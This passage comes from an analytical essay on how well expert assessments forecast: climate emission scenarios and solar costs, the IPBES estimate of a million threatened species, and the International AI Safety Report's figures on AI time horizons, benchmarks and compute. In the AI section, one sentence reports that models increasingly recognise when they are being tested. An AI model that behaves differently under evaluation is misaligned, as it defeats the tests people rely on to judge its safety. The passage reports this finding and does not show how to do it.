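Van Vuuren and colleagues went further in April 2026 and judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown slowly. They replaced the old set with seven paths named for their emissions, which no longer include a baseline without any climate policy. Governments roll back existing climate policies in the High path and keep them unchanged in the Medium path.

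| Highest path in each set | Year | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2015–17 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

Hausfather calculated these figures by running all four paths through the same simple climate model, so the drop in the last row comes entirely from lower emissions. In the High path, people release about 3,800 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, half as much as in SSP5-8.5.

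The new ceiling also depends on judgement. Pielke reports that fossil emissions up to 2100 in the High path fell from 4,349 billion tonnes in April's provisional version to 3,438 billion in the final one, a cut of a fifth within months. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) calls the old high paths implausible unless governments sharply reverse their policies despite the economic forces that favour renewables. But the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* adds that temperatures in the High path keep rising after that.

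The lowest path in the old range was also wrong, because it had emissions falling rapidly from 2020 and they did not. The new Very Low path peaks at about 1.8°C of warming before falling back close to 1.5°C.

Specialists still disagree about the central estimate of warming. In 2022 Pielke, Burgess and Justin Ritchie selected the scenarios that best fitted recent emissions and near-term energy projections, and found warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) lowers the median to 2.1°C. Hausfather gives 2.9°C for the Medium path. This gap probably exists partly because the Medium path assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, while scenarios that fit the recent past can include stronger policies later.

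One year's data cannot settle such questions. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that 2026 emissions are slightly above all seven new paths, including High. But the margins are tiny, and the modellers matched their paths to measurements only up to 2023.

President Trump quickly used the change of scenarios to attack the IPCC, posting in May 2026 that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026), which Hausfather helped to write, replied that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and has published nothing calling any of them wrong. That is accurate, but the IPCC had featured RCP8.5 prominently for years, and it was blamed even though other researchers had developed the scenarios.

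### Solar power and carbon capture

Cheap renewables, which modellers had not predicted, helped to make the older high-emissions paths implausible. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

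This was a worse failure than the one on emissions, because the range of emissions scenarios at least included the path emissions actually took, whereas nearly three thousand solar projections all missed in the same direction.

Most models included learning curves in the form of Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. But the modellers also limited how fast solar could spread and set a floor below which its cost could never fall.

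Suppose solar gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows by 44% a year, it doubles every 1.9 years and the cost falls by about 11% a year. If the model limits that growth to 15% a year, doubling takes five years and the cost falls by only about 4% a year. Solar then looks expensive, so the model builds less of it, which makes the limit seem correct.

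The modellers set these limits because many of their models calculate the cheapest energy system assuming perfect knowledge of the future, and without limits they would switch to solar faster than any society could build it. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors, and real prices have repeatedly fallen below them.

A modeller who gave every technology the learning curve of solar panels would also have been wrong, and would have badly underestimated the costs of carbon capture and storage and of nuclear power. Companies have used carbon capture and storage, which traps CO2 and puts it underground, for about fifty years to help extract oil, and Way and colleagues find that its costs have not fallen at all. Nuclear power has become more expensive.

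The modellers could have told the two groups apart by looking at the groups' histories. Solar costs had been falling for decades before 2010, and rates of improvement tend to persist. Way and colleagues tested a method that extends each technology's past rate and estimates the uncertainty. They cite about 6,000 trial forecasts for 50 technologies, each using only data from before the forecast date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. A simpler version of the method, published in 2010, came closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

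The new scenarios still depend heavily on technologies with little history. In the Low-to-Negative path, machines that take CO2 directly from the air remove about 16 billion tonnes a year by 2100. The Global Carbon Project estimates that all new methods of carbon removal together now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. Reaching 16 billion would take growth of about 13% a year for 74 years. That rate is not absurd, since solar output has grown by 44% a year for thirty years. But solar buyers wanted cheap electricity, and few people will pay to remove CO2 unless governments make them.

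### Projecting physics and projecting choices

By 2100, uncertainty about the economy's emissions affects projected warming about as much as uncertainty about how the climate will respond. In Hausfather's calculations, the central estimates for the seven new emissions paths run from 1.6 to 3.3°C, a spread of 1.7°C. The 5–95% range for the Medium path alone, where emissions are fixed, is also 1.7°C wide.

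Scientists can give odds for how the climate will respond to emissions because they can test their estimates against several kinds of evidence, and because the atmosphere responds to a tonne of CO2 in the same way whatever the IPCC publishes. Emissions are harder to put odds on because governments, investors and consumers can read a projection and change course.

A warning can therefore prevent what it predicts, and defenders of RCP8.5 could say that it failed to come true because governments listened. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and existing policies to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to a starting point that was never likely. So the warning could explain at most about two-fifths of the gap, and slower economic growth and cheap solar panels presumably account for some of that share.

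A cost projection can instead be self-fulfilling. Way and colleagues argue that cost estimates strongly influence when and how governments replace fossil fuels. If planners expect solar power to stay expensive, they will order less of it, factories will make fewer panels, and the price will fall more slowly. Prices still fell, partly because some governments, notably Germany's, paid for solar power when it was still expensive. Nobody can say how much more solar power the world would have built with better projections.

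Even Way's method does not forecast these decisions about how much to build, though it is good at projecting the price for a given amount of building. When Way and colleagues tested it on solar, wind and batteries, they gave it the amounts that people later built, and it calculated what the technology would cost.

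## Biodiversity: a famous number that is hard to check

Researchers can compare climate projections with readings from thermometers and tide gauges, but no instrument counts species. Most of the world's animal and plant species do not yet have a scientific name, and biologists may need decades to be sure that even a well-known species is extinct. Yet the most quoted finding about the state of nature comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reported in 2019 that around one million species were threatened with extinction.

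### How IPBES works

IPBES has 153 member governments, whose delegates approve its summaries line by line, as at the IPCC. Its members choose topics one at a time, such as pollinators in 2016 and invasive species in 2023, and commission a global assessment at longer intervals, whereas the IPCC has fixed working groups that report together every few years. The second global assessment is due in 2028. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) lists three jobs besides assessment: developing tools for policymakers, training people in member countries, and publicising the results.

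IPBES differs most in its use of Indigenous and local knowledge. It holds workshops where Indigenous people and local community members comment on the drafts. David Obura, the chair, says in Carbon Brief's *IPBES chair Dr David Obura* (2026) that authors combine this knowledge with published research where they can and otherwise present the two side by side. A herder or fisher may have seen a decline in a place no scientist has surveyed, but such evidence is harder to check because outsiders often cannot look it up. The one-million estimate did not depend on this knowledge.

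*Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES12 Meeting* (Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2026), written by observers at the February 2026 meeting in Manchester, describes delegates debating every word. The disputes resembled the IPCC's. Delegates disagreed about whether to mention the links between biodiversity loss and climate change, and whether to print sector-by-sector figures for spending that harms the environment.

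The United States, a founding member of IPBES, is leaving both it and the IPCC, and for the first time it sent no delegation to an IPBES meeting, held this time in Manchester. It was the largest national contributor in 2024, giving about $1.2 million, but by October 2025 it had paid nothing for that year. Carbon Brief's *Cropped 11 February 2026* (2026) reports that other contributors, mainly Britain and the EU, more than made up the difference in 2025. IPBES still needs to raise another $2.5 million a year, and at the meeting its members put off choosing new topics, partly for lack of money. Luthando Dziba, who runs the secretariat, worries more about losing American experts, some of whom work for the government.

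### Rebuilding the million

The biologist Andy Purvis, who worked on the estimate, set out the calculation in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*. It starts from the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by their risk of extinction. By 2019 the IUCN had assessed nearly 100,000 species and found more than 27,000 of them threatened. Averaged across the groups it had assessed, the share was about 25%. The data on insects were sparse and suggested 10 to 15%, so IPBES used 10%. For the total number of animal and plant species it took a published estimate of 8.1 million, of which it counted 5.5 million as insects:

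(5.5 million × 10%) + (2.6 million × 25%) = 550,000 + 650,000 = 1.2 million

IPBES rounded this to one million. Purvis's notes contain two slips, neither of which affects the headline figure. One note gives the second term as 625,000. Both notes describe insects as three-quarters of all species, although 5.5 million is only 68% of 8.1 million. Using exactly three-quarters would give 1.1 million, which also rounds to one million.

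The assumptions matter much more. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threatened species |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million |
| 5% of insects threatened | 0.9 million |
| 15% of insects threatened | 1.5 million |
| 25% of insects threatened, like other species | 2.0 million |
| 5 million species in total, same share of insects | 0.7 million |
| 20 million species in total, same share of insects | 3.0 million |

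Published estimates of the total number of species range from 3 million to over 100 million. Purvis says that most careful recent estimates lie between 5 and 20 million, which is still enough to change the estimated number of threatened species by a factor of four. The estimated share of insects that are threatened is based on dragonflies worldwide and on bees, butterflies and some beetles in Europe, although most insects live in the tropics.

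Some critics objected that the IUCN assesses the worst-off species first, which would make 25% too high. Purvis replies in *A million threatened species?* that the IUCN assesses whole groups or representative samples. He also thinks undiscovered species are probably in more danger than known ones, because they tend to live in small areas and in regions that have already lost much of their habitat. In 2023 Axel Hochkirch and colleagues found that about 24% of the invertebrates on European Red Lists were threatened. They raised the worldwide estimate of threatened species to two million, close to the figure in the fourth row of the table.

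### "Threatened" is not a date

The Red List classes threatened species as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. Purvis explains that a Vulnerable species has at least a 10% chance of dying out within 100 years if things go on as they are. If all one million species had exactly that chance, about 100,000 would die out within a century. Many are in more danger than that, but the finding gives no date by which a million species, or any other number, will be gone. The finding is closer to a projection than to a forecast, because it assumes that present pressures continue.

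Even the 10% is approximate. Assessors usually list a species because its population is shrinking or its range is small, without calculating a probability.

Birds, the best-recorded group, allow a rough check. The conservation group BirdLife International listed nearly 1,200 threatened bird species in 2000. At the minimum rate for Vulnerable species, about 12 of them would die out in a decade. Purvis reports 10 extinctions or probable extinctions between 1994 and 2004, and another 16 that conservationists prevented. That fits the minimum rate well. But about 180 of the birds were Critically Endangered, a category meant to imply a 50% chance of extinction within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. That implies several dozen extinctions in the decade, far more than the 26 that would have occurred without conservation. Purvis accepts that fewer Critically Endangered species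 have died out than the category implies and attributes this to conservation. The bird figures suggest that the category also overstates the danger, at least over ten years.

The wording of the headline encouraged a stronger reading. Mother Jones (2019) quoted the summary as saying that many species faced extinction "within decades", which can't be checked because it doesn't say how many species or how many decades. The title of Reason's *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct* presented a risk as a certainty, though the article examined the calculation critically. IPBES has also made the claim stronger. Its 2019 estimate was "around" one million species, but in January 2026 Obura spoke of "the fact that more than 1 million species" face extinction, according to Dialogue Earth.

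### Forecasts of extinction that did have dates

Earlier writers had been bolder. In *The Sinking Ark* (1979), the ecologist Norman Myers supposed that the world might lose a million species in the last quarter of the century, an average of 40,000 a year. He offered the figure as an illustration, but others repeated it as an estimate. In 1980, *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, prepared for Jimmy Carter, projected that as many as a fifth of all species could be gone by 2000.

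A fifth of the world's roughly 10,000 bird species would be 2,000, but ornithologists have recorded only about a hundredth as many extinctions. Defenders can say that the forecasts mostly concerned tropical insects, which nobody was counting, and that birds are more mobile and better protected. That could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Purvis argues that some older reports were about species "committed to extinction", meaning those with too little habitat left to survive in the long run, and that journalists missed the distinction. This is a fair account of some of the reports, but the 1980 report gave a date for the extinctions themselves.

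Recorded extinctions are no better as a measure of the true total. Biologists have documented fewer than 900 since 1500, including about 680 vertebrates. Vertebrates are only about 1% of the estimated animal and plant species, so the list mainly reflects where people have looked. To record an extinction, biologists must search a species' whole range and fail to find it, and they can't do that for a beetle nobody has named. About 1.5% of bird and mammal species have died out since 1500. If the same share of all animal and plant species had died out, the total would be about 120,000. But many of the lost birds were flightless island species killed by cats and rats, and insects may have fared better or worse.

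### Estimating extinctions from lost habitat

The calculations behind many extinction forecasts rely on an old observation that larger areas hold more species, though not in proportion. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* gives the usual formula. If people destroy an area *a* of a habitat that originally covered *A*, the fraction of species that will eventually die out is

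1 − ((A − a) ÷ A)^z

where *z* describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* applies the idea to the 5,000 or so bird species of tropical rainforests, with *z* at 0.25. Halving the forest would then eliminate 16% of them, or about 800.

IPBES used this method for a second estimate. It judged that people had reduced the quality and extent of land habitats by 30%, and that about 9% of 5.9 million land species, or roughly half a million, therefore had too little habitat left to survive without restoration. The formula gives 8.5% when *z* is 0.25. Studies of birds, ants and plants have found values of *z* from 0.2 to 0.8, which would put that share between 7% and 25%, or about 400,000 to 1.5 million species.

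In 2011 Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Nature* that the method always overestimates extinctions, by as much as 160%. Ecologists build the curve by searching ever larger areas and counting each species when they first find it. Wiping out a species means destroying every place where it lives, which normally covers more area than ecologists must search to find it once. He and Hubbell proposed counting only species that live nowhere outside the destroyed area. They did not deny that habitat loss was a serious threat.

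Critics replied that their method counts only immediate losses. A species confined to a few small fragments of forest may survive the logging but die out decades later, a delay known as extinction debt. Henrique Pereira and colleagues (2012) also showed that the result depends on where the clearing happens. *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) tested this with three groups of species on four continents. Losses were largest when habitat disappeared from the edge of a region inwards, and the number of species then fell almost in proportion to area. Losses were smaller when destruction spread from the centre and smallest when it was random. The two methods are therefore complementary, and He and Hubbell's "always" was too strong.

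The old method has other weaknesses. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* points out that it assumes species live only in the remaining habitat, though some survive on farmland. The method also ignores how the remaining patches of habitat are arranged.

The formula passed one test that at first seemed to refute it. Settlers cleared much of the forest in eastern North America, yet only four of its about 200 bird species died out. Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins (1995) found that at most 28 of those species lived only in that region, so the others could survive elsewhere. Applied to the 28, the formula predicted slightly fewer extinctions than the four that happened. The test covers few species, but it shows that a sound formula can produce badly wrong forecasts when applied to the wrong species.

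### Did governments act?

In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity set 20 targets for 2020. The 2019 assessment correctly said that they would probably miss most of them, a claim that readers could check within two years. In September 2020 the convention's review, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5*, found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partly met six.

In December 2022, governments replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030 and four goals for 2050. The framework quotes the 2019 IPBES assessment's estimate that around one million species face extinction. Its targets also cover the five main causes of loss the assessment identified: changes in land and sea use, overexploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. So the assessment influenced what governments promised.

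It has had less influence on what they do. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the 196 parties have set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets assessed are on track. Countries have been more willing to create incentives for conservation than to cut harmful subsidies. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Yerevan in October 2026 agreed that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they acted much faster.

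The 2016 pollinator assessment, often cited as the platform's practical success, probably helped to spread policies that some governments had already begun. It gave governments something specific to protect, since bees and other pollinators contribute to most leading food crops. England had published a national pollinator strategy in 2014 and the United States in 2015. In December 2016 the Netherlands launched a coalition of countries that promised strategies of their own, and in 2018 the convention's parties adopted a plan of action. The European Union also banned the outdoor use of three insecticides in 2018, but that followed a review by its own food safety agency.

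Newer assessments have met more resistance. In December 2024, IPBES members approved the summaries of two reports, one of which named the concentration of power and wealth as an underlying cause of biodiversity loss. Ten months later, the convention's scientific advisory body could not agree even to "welcome" the reports. Lim (2025), in *CBD*, reports that Argentina, Brazil, Russia and India would accept only "takes note of". Argentina called the reports unbalanced and too prescriptive, Brazil feared they could be used to justify trade restrictions, and Russia wanted authors from more countries. Lim regretted the outcome but thought some of these concerns were valid. At the Yerevan talks, a handful of countries were again accused of trying to weaken the science, according to AFP's *Nations accused of undermining science at UN nature talks*.

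### What a panel can do about an untestable headline

Forecasts that Germany's forests would die proved wrong within a few years. Nobody will be able to check the estimate of a million threatened species so quickly. Even if 100,000 of them die out over the next century, most will be insects that nobody has named. Whether people accept the number will therefore depend on trust. *Biodiversity and species extinction*, by two of the assessment's authors, reports that critics who doubted the number went on to question the whole report and IPBES itself.

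A panel in this position can still let readers check the inputs. Within four years, Hochkirch and colleagues challenged the share of insect species that IPBES had counted as threatened, because they could see which figure it had used. But at the launch readers had only the Summary for Policymakers, and Purvis explained the calculation after journalists and researchers asked him where the number came from. A panel should print the calculation and a range beside the headline number, and say whether that number is a best estimate or a cautious one. IPBES chose low values for both the total number of species and the share of insects threatened, so "at least about a million" would have described its intention better than "around a million".

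The 2028 assessment can also make smaller claims that can be checked sooner, as IPBES did with the 2020 targets. For instance, it could forecast how many of the world's bird and mammal species will die out by 2040, with and without new conservation work. Biologists watch those groups closely enough to give a fairly clear answer, and a large error would be a reason to distrust the same method for insects.

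## The International AI Safety Report

The scientists who write the International AI Safety Report have already found that claims about artificial intelligence are tested within months, whereas the question of whether a million species were really at risk may never be settled. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people can limit that harm. General-purpose AI means systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that can handle many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software.

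In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments asked for a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. According to a press release from the report, the British government commissioned it and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs the secretariat.

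### Governments nominate but do not approve

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then went to AI companies, campaign groups, senior scientists and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments. The writers decided which comments to adopt. The panel gave only technical advice, governments did not approve the text, and Bengio had final responsibility for the report.

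Delegates therefore cannot cut passages from this report, as they did from the IPCC's summary in Berlin. But they have not agreed to its contents either, so a minister who dislikes a passage can attribute it to Bengio's team alone. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated a panel member, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. China is among the 29, but the United States is not, although American companies build most of the leading models and the US government has the most power over them. The report came out in the same winter that the United States announced its departure from the IPCC and IPBES. Americans still take part as writers and advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft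 and OpenAI all reviewed the draft.

This arrangement helps the report come out quickly and in plain wording, but it puts the report's legitimacy at risk because one government commissioned it and one scientist, Bengio, is responsible for it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's new panel on AI, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A government that finds such warnings exaggerated can dismiss the whole International AI Safety Report as his opinion.

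### Five texts in under two years

The writers published an interim version in May 2024 for the second summit, in Seoul. In January 2025 they replaced it with the first full edition, which included later results, for the third summit, in Paris. They had stopped collecting evidence for that edition in early December. A few weeks later OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. It did far better than earlier models on hard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front, but the chapters still described AI as it had been before o3.

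By October 2025 the writers had decided that a yearly report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they published a short update. Since January, the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take experts days, and from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions from more than 100 fields. In a press release from the International AI Safety Report, Bengio called the update a bridge to the next edition. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. According to the International AI Safety Report, the number of companies with a framework for managing AI risks more than doubled in 2025, but nobody could yet tell how well the frameworks worked.

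The second full edition came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, and covered evidence published before December. Its most quoted figure was that the best AI agents could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2.5 hours. It came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. On 19 December METR added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to its results. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast, gives that model's figure as 4 hours 50 minutes, so the report's figure was about half the best available measurement when it was published. This time Bengio's foreword did not mention any later results.

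The International AI Safety Report is produced very quickly by the IPCC's standard, but a yearly report is a poor place for numbers that double within months. METR publishes its numbers on a web page and adds models as it tests them. The report's writers could do the same for the few quantities that change fastest and keep the long report for judgements that last longer.

### The evidence dilemma

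Bengio and colleagues call the central problem for governments the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people open to serious harm. The UN's panel on AI describes a similar problem. Governments faced a similar choice over acid rain, and West Germany acted early while the United States waited for research.

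The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it is unusually open about what nobody knows. Each part of the 2026 edition lists gaps in the evidence. According to the list for future capabilities, researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a given ability, or how far a high test score will carry over into useful work. They do not know whether data, energy, chips or money will run short. They also have very little evidence on whether AI that helps with AI research will speed up its own improvement, since large experiments may remain slow and may still need human supervision. A similar list from the ozone committees of the 1970s might have included reactions on solid particles.

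A model's performance depends heavily on how testers phrase a request, so failing a test is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. The International AI Safety Report also states that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### Four scenarios without odds

For the long view the writers used four scenarios for 2030 that they developed with the OECD.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical parallel |
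|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Training methods reach their limits, or investment falls | The speed of airliners, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer and correct some of its own errors | Gains continue but cost more, and reasoning methods do not carry over well to new fields | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
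| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can finish many month-long digital jobs under broad direction | Larger training runs and new algorithms overcome present weaknesses | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though mostly not at physical tasks | Breakthroughs, and AI that increasingly helps to build AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

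Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none a probability, and they say there is little agreement among experts on which is most likely. This is honest, but it leaves officials to estimate the probabilities themselves, as the IPCC's unranked emissions scenarios did. Someone who treated the four as equally likely would put a 25% chance on a standstill, although Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that most experts expect AI to keep improving.

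The scenarios are not forecasts, but each describes a path that begins "after 2025", so one can already compare them with a year of events. In the first scenario, gains stop, and in the second, they continue more slowly than before. Neither happened in 2026, when progress on software and mathematics sped up, though progress could still slow or stall later. Events so far have stayed within the range of the scenarios, unlike those that the old ozone estimates tried to predict. But the range runs from no progress at all to machines that can do almost any mental work, so it would have been hard for events to fall outside it.

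### Other people's probabilities

The 2026 edition does contain some probabilities from surveys of forecasters. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Their median estimate was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

In a pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects.

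The forecasters were asked about six years of progress in two, which is a threefold speed-up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study covers one company, and much of its published text is blacked out. Although a twofold speed-up is less than the forecasters were asked about, the finding makes their 8% look low.

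Outside these surveys, the International AI Safety Report expresses likelihood in words. It says that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but its introduction has no key like the IPCC's that ties the word to a probability, so readers cannot tell whether it means 60% or 95%. Most of the report's claims therefore cannot be scored for calibration, even if events soon show whether they were right.

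### Working out the time horizon

The 2.5-hour figure is a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has a simple form:

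odds of success = (H ÷ t)^b

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Bengio and colleagues report a horizon of 2.5 hours, or 20 to 30 minutes if the agent must succeed 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, *b* is about 0.77 and the curve implies a 41% chance of success on a four-hour task. They say that success at four hours falls below 25%, but on this curve that would not happen until about ten hours. They may have been describing raw results instead of the fitted curve, but readers would think that the models' success rate drops sharply just beyond their horizon.

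The writers also said that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. On that trend, a year's growth from 2.5 hours gives:

2.5 hours × 2^(12 ÷ 7) = 8.2 hours

The 2.5-hour figure dates from the second half of 2025, so up to 15 months may have passed by November 2026, which would raise the projection to 11 hours. That month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend in the 2026 edition therefore gave a horizon that was too low by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3 after little more than a year.

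METR changed its tasks between the two figures. It enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, days before the edition came out, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended ones. The ratio of the two figures is therefore only approximate, but the change of tasks cannot explain the whole gap. In May, while still using the January set, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned the same day that the tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That suggests the model had reached about 16 hours, when the seven-month trend would have given no more than about 6.

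ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Systematic errors in those times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because such errors shift the old and new horizons together. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which remains untested, their times are too short and recent progress has been even faster than it looks.

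Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so a model can get from one to the other with little improvement. Beyond 30 minutes, each further multiple requires real progress. Unlike the growth from 2.5 hours to 27 hours, the six-year trend included the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes.

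Bengio and colleagues had reason to doubt the seven-month doubling time before they published the International AI Safety Report. Their October 2025 article noted that the time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Tripling in seven months means doubling every 4.4 months, and at that rate a horizon of 2.5 hours would reach almost 17 hours in a year. It is often sensible to trust a long trend over a short one, as the emissions boom of the 2000s showed, but the report could have included both trends to show governments how much they differed.

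### A benchmark and a compute projection

FrontierMath gives a similar result. Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 25%, and the experts they surveyed gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% on the easier, undergraduate-level problems by 2030. In September 2026 the Chinese technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier. The best score on that tier had been about 5% in July 2025. The forecast was about different problems, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest ones would surely score above 75% on the undergraduate ones.

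Half of all median forecasts should come true early, so one early arrival doesn't prove bad calibration. An arrival about four years early on a forecast for 2030 is stronger evidence of it, but we can't tell whether the experts were badly calibrated without knowing how much probability they gave to such a fast rise. The 2026 edition gives only their medians, though it could have added the 90% range beside each one in a few words.

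The first full edition's best-known projection was about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to the summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), leading companies were quadrupling their compute each year, which would mean 10,000 times as much in 2030 as in 2023. Quadrupling for seven years gives an increase of about 16,000 times, so the published figure was rounded down considerably.

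A year later, the International AI Safety Report put growth in compute at five times a year, but its projections are inconsistent. The body of the chapter says this trend would mean about 3,000 times today's compute by 2030, which is five years of fivefold growth. The chapter's summary says 125 times, which is three years of growth. The report does not explain this 25-fold difference, which line-by-line approval might have caught.

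Nobody can yet judge the projection for 2030, and early evidence is mixed. The writers estimated that the largest training runs had passed 10^26 operations by 2025, so fourfold growth would put the largest run of 2026 above 4 × 10^26. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that led the field, with less than 10^26, and that outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. The projection was about the largest run anywhere, so another company may have kept to the trend. But AI became much more capable in 2026 even though not every leading developer followed the trend, which makes compute a weaker guide to capability than the first edition's readers probably supposed. Bengio and colleagues had already written in October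 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

### Did events match the first edition?

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories in the first edition. As evidence, they note that AI had become more capable, cheaper and more widely used, that companies had announced huge investments, and that agents could carry out longer tasks.

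The statement is true for 2025, but it was easy to satisfy. Dobbe notes that the first edition described broad disagreement about how far AI would progress. Rapid progress was one of the possibilities it left open, and a slow year could have matched another. The writers also don't compare any number in the first edition with a later measurement. The independent tracking that Pielke and Jonassen proposed for the IPCC would suit this report, whose findings quickly become outdated. Readers would learn more from a table of a dozen numerical claims, with the conditions and outcome for each, than from the word "consistent".

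The report stresses an "evaluation gap", meaning that models do better on tests than in real work, and this qualitative claim has held up well. In November 2026, after time horizons had grown about tenfold, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

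### Too technical, too speculative or too cautious

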